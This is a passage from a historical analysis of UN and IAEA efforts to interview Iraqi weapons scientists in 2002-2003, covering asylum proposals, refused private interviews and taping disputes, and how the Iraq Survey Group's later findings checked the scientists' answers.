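An official told Tyler that the UN "has no capacity to grant asylum", so the scheme depended on national immigration law. American law then allowed this kind of protection for no more than 100 experts and family members a year, according to a letter that five arms control experts wrote to senators (Institute for Science and International Security, 2002). They supported a bill that Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter had introduced on 8 October 2002. They quoted Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head, as saying that with 100 green cards to hand out, UNSCOM "could have quickly accounted for the weapons programs".

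The experts also argued that Iraq would struggle to rebuild its programmes if the scientists left, and that resettling even a few dozen nuclear specialists would devastate its ability to make a bomb. If that was true, taking scientists abroad would help to disarm Iraq whatever they said in their interviews. But Iraq might also reasonably fear losing its best physicists and chemists for good, which gave it a reason to keep them at home even if it had nothing to hide.

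The Senate passed the bill by voice vote in November, just before adjourning for the year, according to Fox News' *Bill gives Iraq scientists safe haven*. Legilist shows that the bill reached the House Judiciary Committee on 22 November, and the House did not act on it. Biden's supporters revived it as S. 205, printed in the Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003). It would have admitted up to 500 people who had worked on Iraq's weapons programmes, along with relatives, and let them become permanent residents later. The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 March 2003, one day after the American attack began, as Agres noted in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*. The inspectors had left two days before the vote. The House referred the bill to the same committee on 24 March, according to the U.S. Congress' *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), and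 it never became law.

### Who counts as family

The resolution did not define "family members". UN officials asked Tyler how many relatives would count in a country of clans, where an extended family can include dozens or hundreds of people. Twenty scientists with thirty relatives each would mean moving more than 600 people. If inspectors took only wives and children abroad, the regime could still punish brothers, parents and cousins. Blix had made this objection before Christmas.

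S. 205 covered spouses, sons and daughters of any age, parents, and any other relative the US Attorney General chose to accept. But the Attorney General's decision was final, and a scientist in Baghdad could not have known before he left whether his brother would be accepted.

A UN expert pointed out a harder problem to Tyler, one that arises even with a small family. A senior official might agree to be interviewed abroad as part of his job, but he has no official reason to take his wife out of her job and his children out of school. If he wants to convince Saddam Hussein that he is coming back, he leaves them behind. If he asks to bring them, he alerts the regime, while he is still in Iraq, that he may defect. The scientists with the most to reveal have the strongest reason to use the family clause and face the greatest danger if they ask to.

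Advocates of a tougher approach wanted inspectors to order every scientist on a list to report with his family. They argued that bringing a family would then reveal nothing, and Saddam Hussein could not blame the scientist for going. Once abroad, each scientist could decide whether to stay. If the list was long enough to include many people with nothing to tell, this would hide a scientist's intentions when he left Iraq, but not after he chose whether to return. Anyone who stayed abroad would expose his remaining relatives to reprisals, and anyone who returned would have to convince Iraqi intelligence that he had said nothing. American and UN officials thought that returning would be very risky. The plan also required inspectors to force hundreds of people, most of them under no suspicion, to leave their homes, which Blix had refused to do.

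### What asylum does to the evidence

Iraq accused the United States of trying to lure scientists abroad and pay them for false information, as The Irish Times' *Inspectors to talk to Iraqi scientists in Cyprus* reported. The accusation was self-serving, but scientists interviewed abroad might indeed have given false information. The White House was publicly insisting that Iraq possessed banned weapons, so a scientist who wanted a new life in America would have known what his hosts hoped to hear, even if no one told him.

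The conditions in S. 205 would have added to that pressure. An applicant had to have "critical and reliable information" about a weapons programme and be willing to give it to the US government. The bill required only that he "may be willing" to give it to UN inspectors too. Someone who could describe the programmes of the 1980s might have qualified, but someone who said truthfully that nothing had happened since 1991 had less to offer than someone with a story about hidden weapons. Applicants also had to truthfully disclose everything they knew, and to give up most of their rights to fight deportation until they became permanent residents. These rules would discourage lying if officials could recognise a lie, but officials who were sure that the weapons existed might well have mistaken an honest denial for one.

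Even so, asylum could make testimony more useful by making denials more informative, which may not be the benefit its supporters expected. Suppose that without asylum, 5 in 100 scientists would report hidden weapons if there were any, and 1 in 100 would invent them if there were none. A report of weapons is then five times as likely if the weapons exist (a likelihood ratio of five). If asylum raises the two numbers to 60 and 10, that ratio rises only to six. Without asylum, 95 in 100 scientists would deny everything if the weapons existed and 99 would if they did not, so a denial is almost useless as evidence. With asylum, those numbers fall to 40 and 90, so a denial is less than half as likely if the weapons exist as it is if they don't.

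These figures are invented, and if a larger share of stories were false, the result for accusations would no longer hold. But inspectors can check an accusation that names a place by going there, while they have no comparable test for a denial. The benefit depends on offering asylum whatever the scientist says. If only those who report weapons can stay, a scientist who knows of none must either lie or go home. Anyone who writes an asylum clause into an agreement on AI would also have to decide whether asylum depends on what the researcher says.

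### Whether anyone could consent freely

In January 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, said that Saddam Hussein had ordered the killing of any scientist who cooperated in an interview, and of the scientist's family. Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* (2003) reported the claim, for which Wolfowitz cited "multiple sources" without naming them. Even a scientist who didn't know of such an order could be afraid, because he had lived under this government for decades, and American officials said its intelligence services routinely killed people they suspected of helping foreign countries.

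Refusing was also dangerous because it could look like concealment, over which the United States was threatening to attack Iraq. Amin told the BBC in February that Iraq was encouraging its scientists to talk but could not force them to (Al Bawaba, *Iraq says scientists free to talk*, 2003). He may have meant it, since by then Iraq had good reason to want cooperative witnesses. But a scientist whose government had punished disclosure for years could not easily tell whether its encouragement was sincere or a test of loyalty.

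This made a refusal very hard for inspectors to interpret. A scientist might refuse to go abroad because he feared for his family, whether or not he had a secret. Others, like Hamza, may simply have wanted to stay in their own country. Blix was right not to take people against their will, but a refusal he respected may still have been made under pressure. An inspector could have asked a scientist in private whether he wanted to leave, but the scientists were refusing private meetings.

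### No interview abroad took place

Finding a host country was difficult. In the Mail & Guardian's *Iraqi scientists questioned* (2002), British sources mentioned problems with Iraq's neighbours Turkey and Jordan but expected Britain to give asylum to scientists who provided information. Cyprus, where UNMOVIC already had a field office, was willing to help, but a source quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus would facilitate UN in Iraqi scientist interviews* (2002) said scientists and their families could not stay long. The foreign minister, Ioannis Cassoulides, spoke of a few days and called their arrival a high security risk. Any scientist who did not want to go home would therefore have needed a second country within days.

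In January, Cypriot officials expected to put the families up in the inspectors' hotel in Larnaca, and the US ambassador to the UN said he expected interviews abroad to begin. But Cyprus had received no formal request, and Amin said the only approach to Iraq had been an oral one from a single inspector. At the end of February, UNMOVIC was still examining the practical arrangements.

Blix had come to accept the idea by 7 March, when he told the Council that Iraq now seemed to be encouraging people to do without minders and tape recorders, but that it was difficult to rule out undue influence anywhere inside the country. Interviews abroad might rule it out, and he intended to request some "shortly". Inspections ended on 17 March and the staff left the next day (Blix 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*). The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq,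 2002-2003* counts 14 private interviews by UNMOVIC and mentions none abroad. UNMOVIC almost certainly held none there, since it had not requested any by 7 March.

The IAEA said it had not reached the stage of taking scientists abroad for interviews. It had, however, settled where the interviews would take place, whom it would ask for and what guarantees of asylum they would have if they wanted it. This suggests that the practical problems could be solved, but solving them had taken most of the four months between the resolution and the inspectors' departure. In the last weeks the IAEA interviewed three Iraqis outside Iraq, but they were already exiles, so their interviews did not test whether a scientist still working in Baghdad would have agreed to leave.

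## Private interviews in Baghdad, November 2002 to March 2003

No scientist went abroad, so the inspectors had to use their new interview rights inside Iraq. For ten weeks UNMOVIC could not persuade any of them to talk without a witness. Three agreed in early February, just before high-level talks, and eleven more in the last weeks before the inspectors left. The IAEA accepted weaker conditions and learned more, partly because it had documents to check people's answers against.

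### Questions in the workplace

Most of the questioning took place during unannounced inspections, with minders present. Iraq often sent as many as five minders for each inspector, until it agreed in January to keep the numbers about equal (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*).

Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Mohammed Aldouri, sent the Security Council a daily account of what the inspectors did and asked. Aldouri (2003), in *Identical letters dated 28 January 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, described an IAEA visit to Babil University. The inspectors asked the dean of engineering how many teachers and graduate students he had and what research they did, then separately asked senior staff of two other colleges the same questions. At a grain laboratory that day, UNMOVIC's biologists asked whether anyone there had expertise in toxins. Employees could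 answer such questions safely in front of an official, and the inspectors could check many of the answers by looking around the building.

The IAEA learned from these conversations where people worked, what they did and who their superiors were. The IAEA (2003) called such information "essential" for judging whether its picture of Iraq's programmes was complete. According to RFE/RL, Blix also thought interviews with minders present "are not useless", but he did not want interviews in which people were intimidated.

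In December 2002, an IAEA team interviewed one scientist at length at Baghdad's technical university. The inspectors chose a private office at random and used no cameras or recorders, according to UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme*. The random choice made the room harder to bug, but the scientist asked for an Iraqi witness.

### Refusals in January

When UNMOVIC wanted to interview someone alone, it gave the name to Iraq's monitoring directorate, which told the person when and where to come. The government therefore knew about the interviews in advance. They often took place at the Al-Hayat Tower Hotel in Baghdad.

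On 27 January a man arrived at the hotel with an Iraqi official. Aldouri (2003), in *Identical letters dated 27 January 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, wrote that a representative of the directorate had encouraged the man to talk, and that he agreed on condition that a friend could sit in as a witness. UNMOVIC refused, and the interview did not take place. Another person made the same demand the next day. On 1 February a third person brought a witness and would not talk without him, according to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2003).

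The first two people the IAEA asked to interview privately wanted an Iraqi government representative in the room. The IAEA (2003) reported that on 25 January a team flew by helicopter with directorate officials to a facility in the north to seek a private interview with a third person. He also refused to talk alone, so the inspectors interviewed him with an official present. UNMOVIC cancelled its formal interviews when it could not hold them on its own terms.

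Published counts of UNMOVIC's requests differ. Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, said that UNMOVIC had asked 11 people. The next day the inspectors' spokesman, Hiro Ueki, gave the figure as 16 people in a statement published by the IAEA (2003), while UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* quoted him as saying 13. A correction from the IAEA (2003) on 29 January explained that UNMOVIC had made 16 requests to 13 people, asking three of them twice. Blix's figure was probably a day or two old, since UNMOVIC had asked for one more person on 26 January and another on the 27th, which would bring the total to 13.

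On 20 January Iraq promised Blix and ElBaradei that it would encourage people to accept private interviews. UNMOVIC asked three people for private interviews both before and after that promise, and they refused both times.

### A tape recorder in place of a minder

On 6 February a biological weapons scientist became the first to meet UNMOVIC without a witness. They talked at the hotel for about three and a half hours, according to *Identical letters dated 6 February 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Aldouri, 2003). But Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003) reported that General al-Saadi announced the meeting at a press conference while it was going on, and that a source at the directorate named the scientist. If inspectors had gone to an undeclared site the next morning, Iraqi officials would have known whom to suspect of informing them.

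The following evening, UNMOVIC questioned a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for about two and a half, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*. For the next three weeks, nobody accepted UNMOVIC's interview terms.

The reason for the refusals had changed, however. In January people had insisted on a witness, but now they came alone and objected to the format. Biological scientists did this on 8 February, according to the IAEA's *Media advisories* (2003), and again on 11 and 12 February. Aldouri's *Identical letters dated 13 February 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2003) reports that the next attempt failed because a specialist asked UNMOVIC to "authenticate" the meeting by taping it, and UNMOVIC refused. Ueki said on 18 February that the people UNMOVIC had approached since the first three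 had insisted on a tape, according to Reuters' *Iraqi scientists have said they will agree to interviews* (2003).

Blix had suggested in January that people wanted a witness so that they could prove they had said nothing the authorities did not want them to say. A tape can serve the same purpose if the interviewee keeps it, and the IAEA's interviewees had at first insisted on keeping theirs, as ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. A scientist who takes a tape home cannot easily refuse to give it to the authorities. He knows this before the interview starts, so he will say only what he would have said with an official in the room.

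Taping interviews also puts pressure on scientists who would rather not be recorded. Once several scientists have brought recorders, officials may ask why the next one did not. A scientist with nothing to hide has good reason to tape his interview, but doing so exposes a colleague who wants to speak freely to more suspicion.

Some scientists may have had other reasons, such as fear of being charged with spying, because Iraq was publicly accusing the inspectors of asking questions on behalf of intelligence services. They might also have worried that the inspectors would misquote them in a dispute that could end in war. A recording kept only by the inspectors would have protected them from being misquoted, but they could not have used it to reassure anyone at home.

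The two inspectorates handled taping differently. On 13 February, the day UNMOVIC turned down the specialist who wanted his interview taped, the IAEA interviewed another specialist for three and a half hours in a Baghdad hotel. He was a senior engineer connected with Iraq's use of aluminium tubes, according to UN News' *UN interviews senior Iraqi engineer on aluminium tubes as inspections continue* (2003). ElBaradei reported the next day, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), that his inspectors had held four interviews "in private" and that the interviewees had taped them. No Iraqi official was in the room, but UNMOVIC would not have counted any of the four as private because they were taped.

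ElBaradei accepted such conditions because his inspectors could cross-check what they heard. This made more sense for the IAEA than for UNMOVIC. The IAEA was asking about recent purchases, for which it could obtain contracts, drawings and samples, so it could test even a guarded answer. UNMOVIC wanted to know what people had poured into the ground in 1991, and for much of that it had only their word. By holding out, UNMOVIC also kept pressure on Iraq to let people come without recorders, and some eventually did. But holding out left it with three private interviews after three months in the country.

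### What changed in March, and whose choice it had been

People began to accept UNMOVIC's terms on 28 February. The IAEA (2003) reported that by 12 March UNMOVIC had held ten more private interviews and had failed to hold five others because the person insisted on a condition. The IAEA also held two interviews without taping them in the ten days before 7 March.

| Date in 2003 | People UNMOVIC had asked | UNMOVIC interviews with no witness or tape | IAEA interviews with no Iraqi observer | Source |
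|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 | 0 (3 requests) | Blix; IAEA |
| 28 January | 13 (16 requests) | 0 | – | IAEA |
| 14 February | – | 3 | 4, all taped | Blix; IAEA |
| 18 February | – | 3 | 5, taping allowed | Reuters |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 | – | UNMOVIC |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | 2 untaped in the last ten days | UNMOVIC; IAEA |
| 12 March | – | 13 | – | IAEA |
| End of inspections | 54 interviews requested | 14 | – | Arms Control Association |

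The final ratio of 14 to 54 does not show this change. Only three of the first 28 people had agreed by the end of February, but in the next two weeks UNMOVIC succeeded in ten of the 15 cases that depended on the interviewee's conditions. The last figure counts interviews, not people, so it may also include repeated requests to the same person. Other interviews did not take place because one expert was abroad and the inspectors could not find another.

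Iraq said throughout that each scientist decided for himself whether to accept a private interview. Whether or not an interview took place, Aldouri wrote in almost the same words that the directorate had told the person about the appointment and encouraged him to go. He wrote this about the failed meetings of 27 January and 13 February, the successful one of 6 February, and two more that succeeded on 3 March (Aldouri (2003), in *Identical letters dated 3 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*). If officials did the same thing each time, their encouragement cannot explain why people started to accept.

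The timing suggests that the government's wishes strongly influenced whether scientists accepted private interviews. The first three to accept had all refused before. They changed their minds just before Blix and ElBaradei arrived for talks on 8 and 9 February, and Iraq told UNMOVIC of the change. Seven more accepted in the week before Blix briefed the Council on 7 March. Scientists acting on their own fears would be unlikely to change their minds just before diplomatic meetings. ElBaradei thought that growing international pressure might explain why Iraq had become more forthcoming, particularly about private interviews.

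Individuals may still have had some choice. According to Aldouri (2003), *Identical letters dated 4 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, one expert met UNMOVIC alone on 4 March while another insisted on a recording, although the directorate said it had encouraged both men in the same way. Perhaps the second man was more afraid or did not believe the encouragement, or officials may have told the two men different things. A scientist who came without a tape in March had probably concluded that his government would allow it. That made him easier to interview, but it did not mean he felt free to contradict the government. He also could not be sure that nobody was listening, a worry ElBaradei was still looking for ways to address.

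### The papers in a scientist's house

On 16 January inspectors acting on intelligence searched the home of a former employee of Iraq's atomic energy commission. They found about 2,000 pages by the IAEA's count, or 3,000 by Blix's, mostly about lasers and their use in enriching uranium. Some pages had classification markings.

Blix told the Council on 27 January that he suspected Iraq of placing documents in private homes to make them hard to find. Iraq replied that research staff sometimes took papers home. Blix's suspicion was reasonable, since Hussein Kamel had said in 1995 that employees took documents home on instruction. But the papers in this case fitted Iraq's explanation better. The IAEA read them and found technical reports, minutes, personal notes and student theses about activities and sites it already knew. ElBaradei reported in February that they appeared to be the scientist's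 own files and did not change the IAEA's conclusions about the laser programme.

The scientist was Hamza, who publicly ruled out leaving Iraq. The Iraqi authorities let inspectors into private homes but complained about the intrusion. The search showed other scientists that the inspectors could bring trouble too. A researcher with old notes at home might have hesitated to meet them afterwards, even if the notes were harmless.

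### What the interviews helped to settle

The IAEA's best result was on aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes between 2000 and 2002, and several governments feared it wanted them for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Iraq said they were for copying an 81-millimetre rocket. By late January the inspectors had visited the rocket factories, taken samples, and confirmed that the rocket programme existed.

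That did not fully answer the question, because a country that makes rockets can still want tubes for something else. The IAEA also had to explain why Iraq had asked suppliers for such tight tolerances on the tubes' dimensions. It asked Iraq for the reason and obtained design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. It also interviewed people who had worked on the project, including the engineer it met on 13 February.

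According to the history that emerged, engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their first copies worked badly. The project stalled for long periods, and each successive review committee changed the specifications. Iraq had also let most of an earlier shipment of 160,000 tubes spoil in poor storage, which explained why it now wanted a protective coating. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

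ElBaradei credited both the interviews and the documents, without separating what each had contributed. The documents probably mattered more, because engineers who knew that the tubes could become a reason for war had a strong incentive to say they were for rockets, whether or not that was true. But when an engineer explains why a committee changed a tolerance years earlier, inspectors can check the details against the minutes, which may make little sense without the explanation.

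Interviews played a smaller part in two other nuclear questions. Iraqi staff and documents indicated that a contract for a magnet factory, which might have supplied centrifuge parts, would not go ahead. The IAEA also planned interviews about 32 tonnes of HMX, an explosive that could be used in nuclear weapons. Iraq said it had blended the HMX into industrial explosives, mainly for quarrying. ElBaradei warned that his inspectors might never reach a firm conclusion, because they had no technical way to measure explosives that had already been detonated.

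Iraq and Niger both denied that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, but their denials settled little. Iraq was more helpful in explaining that one of its officials had visited several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999, and that it thought this trip might have given rise to the reports. The IAEA settled the matter by comparing the format, contents and signatures of the alleged purchase papers with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. It concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the purchase papers were not authentic.

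UNMOVIC had no comparable success. Blix called its first three private interviews "informative" but did not tell the Council what his inspectors had learned. According to the Arms Control Association, UNMOVIC acknowledged in its final report on the inspections that neither its own work nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the long list of unresolved questions.

### The people who destroyed the weapons

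The names of weapons staff were useful even before anyone was interviewed. Blix (2003) pointed out in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* that if former weapons staff had moved to peaceful jobs, this would lend some support to Iraq's claim that the programmes had ended. The IAEA's first list of 214 nuclear staff gave their current workplaces, and its inspectors had met many of them by late January. A scientist can say where he works without incriminating anybody, and an inspector can go there to check.

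Iraq's lists of its chemical weapons specialists remained incomplete to the end. Iraq had named fewer than 132 people for the whole programme, while UNMOVIC's databases listed more than 325 with research or production roles at Muthanna alone, according to the IAEA (2003). On 14 March Iraq supplied another 183 names. Even if none was a repeat, the two lists together had fewer names than UNMOVIC already had for Muthanna.

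The most valuable lists named people who had taken part in the secret destruction of weapons in 1991. The first, with 83 names from the chemical programme, came with a letter dated 12 February. Days earlier, Iraq had suggested that technical methods might show how much anthrax and two VX precursors it had poured into the ground. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could measure this so many years later, and Blix concluded that he still needed documents and testimony from the people who had handled the material.

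Bombs were easier to account for because metal survives. Excavations in February and March accounted for 104 of the 157 R-400 bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed at one site, in addition to 24 that UNSCOM had dug up earlier. The liquid in two of them tested positive for anthrax. But inspectors could not tell from bomb casings how much agent Iraq had made in total or what had happened to the agent it stored in bulk.

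UNMOVIC began to question people who had taken part in the destruction only in its last days in Iraq. The IAEA (2003) reported that UNMOVIC interviewed a man on 10 March who had helped to destroy chemical precursors, and another on 12 March who had done similar work at Muthanna. UNMOVIC left before it could interview those who had destroyed the anthrax. Blix told the Council in June that his inspectors had reached no more than a handful of the people on the lists. He thought more interviews might have helped with some of the open questions, though the regime had "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews". He expected witnesses to be able to tell what they knew now that Saddam Hussein was gone.

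## Checking the scientists' answers against what was found after the invasion

Blix expected witnesses to talk once Saddam Hussein was gone, and they soon had the chance. In May 2003 the United States created the Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,600 staff, including British and Australian members. Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy head, led its investigation from January 2004. By the time the investigation finished that September, the group had interviewed hundreds of Iraqis about the weapons programmes and the regime, as Duelfer recounts in *Finding the Truth*. The group could check their answers against captured documents and physical evidence, although looters had reached many of the sites first. Some of its experts had already questioned the same scientists for the UN in the 1990s.

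The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had stocks of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in 2003. It left open the possibility that Iraq had some weapons, but not enough to matter militarily. According to the Iraq Inquiry, British officials drafted a press statement in April 2005 saying that their government had accepted the group's conclusion that Iraq was "effectively free from WMD" by the mid-1990s. The Iraqis who had denied having weapons were therefore right on the question over which the war was fought.

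### True answers and false ones

On other subjects their answers were less reliable.

| What Iraqis told the UN | What investigators learned later |
|---|---|
| No chemical or biological weapons remained | True, apart from a few old chemical munitions made before 1990 |
| Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 | True, but it had not declared every place where it destroyed biological agent |
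| Hussein Kamel had hidden the documents found at his farm | False: soldiers took them there after he fled |
| Iraq had never put VX into a weapon | False: it had used VX in the war with Iran |
| The declaration of December 2002 was complete | False: engineers were hiding designs for long-range missiles |
| Scientists decided for themselves whether to accept private interviews | Misleading: the government opposed such interviews at first and later relented |

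Iraq's story about the secret destruction was basically true. In July 1991 Saddam Hussein ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons, because the inspections were more thorough than he had expected. Iraq kept no adequate record. General al-Saadi later told the survey group that this decision had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

Iraq also destroyed some of the papers that could have supported its account. After Kamel fled in 1995, a colonel in the Special Republican Guard spent nearly two days burning hidden weapons documents and burned about a quarter of them. Then someone suggested blaming Kamel, and the colonel's trucks took the rest to Kamel's farm at night. In 1998 Saddam Hussein set up a committee to purge the arms factories of records from the old programmes. UNSCOM was therefore right that Iraq was still hiding documents, but the Iraqis who said that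 records no longer existed were often right too.

Iraq falsely claimed in 1998 that it had never used VX in any munition, saying it had never managed to produce it properly. Detainees confirmed that Iraq used VX in its war with Iran, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI* (2005). This supports Kamel's statement in Amman about VX-filled bombs, but it does not settle whether Iraq also filled missile warheads with VX. General Amin, the head of the monitoring directorate, told investigators that Iraq refused to discuss or document its use of chemical weapons because its leaders feared that Iran would demand reparations. That fear would explain why Iraq lied about VX long after it had none left.

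The missile engineers were hiding more recent design work. Tamimi, who ran the Karama missile factory, told a reporter after the invasion that he had worked on designs for a family of missiles, the largest of which was meant to fly six times as far as the one Iraq had declared. The drawings and calculations were hidden off-site. "It was forbidden for us to reveal this information," he said in *Iraq's arsenal was only on paper* (2004). According to Huwaysh, the minister for military industry, Saddam Hussein had asked in early 2002 for a missile with a range of 650 to 750 kilometres. Tamimi's design used two engines from an air-defence missile, and Huwaysh told Saddam that it would reach only 550 kilometres and take three to five years to build.

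UNMOVIC had thought of this design. Its inspectors noticed that Iraq had widened the body of its declared missile enough to fit two such engines side by side, and looked for signs that anyone was trying it. They found none, according to UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report on the activities of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification* (2003). The inspectors had also interviewed people in the missile programme, but the work consisted of drawings and calculations, and the engineers had orders not to mention it. This is the clearest known case from 2002 and 2003 of banned research that interviews failed to reveal.

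Blix had called Iraq's 2002 list of weapons staff inadequate, partly because UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500 people. After the war, an official of the monitoring directorate said that Iraq had padded its earlier declarations with people who had nothing to do with weapons, to confuse the inspectors. Another senior official thought that no more than about 1,100 people, and perhaps only 600, had the essential skills. The survey group could not verify either statement. If Iraq did pad the earlier declarations, the short 2002 list was less suspicious than it looked, although Iraq had certainly left out people who UNMOVIC knew had worked at Muthanna.

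### What the scientists had feared

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell told the Security Council that Saddam Hussein had warned Iraq's scientists of serious consequences for them and their families if they revealed sensitive information to the inspectors. Powell said Iraq had forced them to sign documents acknowledging that they could be put to death for revealing it. If this was true, the scientists' denials were worthless as evidence, and their refusals to meet inspectors in private suggested that they had something to hide.

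Scientists did sign documents under threat of death, but the ones the Iraq Survey Group describes required them to comply with the UN's restrictions or hand over papers. A former employee of the military industries said that in 1993 he had to sign a statement that he was under orders to comply with the restrictions and that the penalty for disobeying was death. He signed similar statements in 1994 or 1995 and again in 1999. In 1996 weapons scientists had to promise to hand over any documents they kept at home, and those who failed to do so could face execution. Huwaysh made his employees sign a similar statement in 1997, and they handed over rooms full of papers.

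Powell's claim may have come from an informant who had heard only that scientists were signing papers on pain of death and misunderstood what the papers forbade, but this is speculation. The documents also did not make scientists free to talk. A scientist who had kept old notes at home now had to fear both the inspectors and his own government if the notes were found. The survey group thought the documents might also have served to keep any continuing weapons research under tight control, so that nobody disclosed it by accident.

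Powell was right that Iraqis could suffer for revealing secrets. Tamimi had orders to hide his designs. Amin told investigators that one brigadier was sentenced to five to ten years in prison after he failed to hide the air force's record of chemical munitions in 1998, even with inspectors kept waiting outside for more than an hour. Duelfer, quoted by the Acronym Institute, wrote of "chronic, systemic fear" among Iraq's best scientists and intellectuals. But the survey group's long account of the regime's strategy does not mention an order to kill scientists who talked to inspectors, which Wolfowitz and Powell had in effect alleged. Such an order may still have been given, since Saddam Hussein often left sensitive decisions unrecorded and his subordinates survived by guessing what he wanted.

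The larger error was assuming that frightened scientists must be hiding weapons. A former official of the monitoring directorate said that interviews with scientists were among the regime's main worries before UNMOVIC arrived. When investigators asked him why, if there was nothing to hide, he replied that the regime saw any such meeting with foreigners as a threat to its security.

Iraq also had secrets that did not concern banned weapons. Before the war, British intelligence received a report that Iraq was keeping a core weapons capability and was worried that interviews abroad could expose its illegal purchases. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, commented that the worry about purchases might concern conventional weapons. This fits the Iraq Survey Group's later finding that Huwaysh had told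 his managers to hide documents from the inspectors because the documents would have revealed purchases of conventional arms from companies in Russia, Belarus and the former Yugoslavia. An engineer who knew about these contracts had good reason to be nervous in a private interview even if he had never worked on a banned weapon.

The post-war evidence also helps explain the pattern of refusals and acceptances in early 2003. Vice-President Ramadan, who led the committee that dealt with the inspectors, at first opposed private interviews but gradually dropped his objections, so the scientists who began to come alone were probably responding to a change in policy. They may have worried that Iraqi intelligence had bugged the hotel, as it had bugged inspectors' rooms in the 1990s. A former officer of the unit responsible said it did not do this in 2002 and 2003, but the scientists could not have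 known that.

### Questioning in custody

Before the invasion, American agencies drew up a blacklist of more than 300 people to arrest. The public knew only the top 55, whose faces appeared on decks of cards, so many Iraqis could not tell whether they were on the list. The United States also announced that people who had worked on banned weapons could face arrest and prosecution. Scientists who had at first been willing to help began to avoid the investigators, and as the insurgency grew, they also feared reprisals for cooperating. Almost all the leading figures nevertheless surrendered or were caught. Many of those who surrendered expected to be held only briefly.

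Some scientists were still in custody nearly two years after the invasion. In March 2005 the Iraq Survey Group counted 105 people from the blacklist in detention and admitted that the list had included technocrats and even opponents of Saddam Hussein. Duelfer wrote that some detainees were overdue for release. In a *Guardian* interview, republished as Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005), he said he wanted it on record that "in respect to the WMD inquiry, we're done."

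The Iraq Survey Group insisted that its questioning had not been hostile. That is its own description, and even polite questioning is different when the questioners can keep someone locked up. The group acknowledged that custody would have affected what people said, and that they might change their accounts once they were free or on trial. According to its report *Regime Strategic Intent*, some detainees played down their own part in the programmes to avoid prosecution, while others spoke fairly candidly and at length.

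The questioning was often poor. Military interrogators had trained to find out where enemy soldiers were, and some cut detainees short when they strayed into politics or strategy. Duelfer compared the task to a murder investigation combined with a doctoral dissertation. Staff kept leaving, sometimes after only a month or two. As a result, many detainees had up to four questioners and answered the same questions dozens of times. The detainees worked out what the Americans wanted to know and developed a "party line", such as blaming everything on Kamel, who was dead, or on Saddam Hussein's son Qusay.

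The detainees could also coordinate their stories. The senior prisoners lived together at Camp Cropper, near Baghdad's airport, and one of them regularly questioned the others after their interviews, so agreement between two detainees was weaker evidence than it looked. The written records made checking even harder, because they did not identify sources specifically and still contained mistakes that investigators had disproved. One report included a detainee's praise for another without noting that the two were married.

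The best questioners knew the subject and the people. Technocrats tended to cooperate, particularly with former UN inspectors whom they had known for years and respected. The head of the missile team, a British former inspector, could quickly tell when an engineer was being evasive and take him through the programme in detail. Saddam Hussein talked to one FBI agent for several hours a day over several months. He was guarded about weapons, but he wanted to shape how history would remember him and knew that his former ministers were giving their own versions.

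Overall, the survey group learned more than the UN had. Besides the use of VX and the undeclared destruction of biological agent, it confirmed that Iraq had used nerve agent against the Shia uprising in Karbala in 1991. Rihab Taha, who had led the biological group, described its research into making growth media inside Iraq to avoid depending on imports (Iraq Survey Group, 2004). The survey group found no direct evidence that Iraq had used this material to grow anthrax after 1991.

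The biggest gain was in understanding the regime's intentions. Saddam Hussein had no written plan for restarting the weapons programmes, but his closest subordinates understood that he wanted to do so once sanctions ended. His secretary said he had told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". This evidence has weaknesses. Jafar Diya Jafar, Saddam Hussein's former science adviser, expected the programmes to resume but had never heard him say they would. Huwaysh once told his questioners that Iraq would have rebuilt many programmes within five years, but another time he said Saddam Hussein had denied wanting to rebuild them if the Security Council kept its promises.

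Custody probably explains only part of these gains. The survey group had far more time and staff for interviews than UNMOVIC, which conducted 14 private interviews, and it had captured documents to work from. Most importantly, the regime had fallen. Several people who were never detained were also valuable sources, and Tamimi described his secret missiles to a reporter over lunch. When asked whether Iraq still had weapons, the detainees gave the same answer that Iraqi scientists had given before the war.

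### Why true denials changed few minds

Before the war, a truthful denial was weak evidence because a false one would have sounded the same. The Iraq Survey Group found that even Huwaysh, who ran the arms industry, began to wonder in 2002 whether Saddam Hussein had hidden something, because he could not understand why President Bush was so sure. Many generals believed Iraq had a secret capability until Saddam told them otherwise late that year. In his *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*, David Kay, who led the search before Duelfer, described programmes split into compartments and protected by fear. If Iraq had kept weapons, most scientists would not have known, and the few who did would have been afraid to say so.

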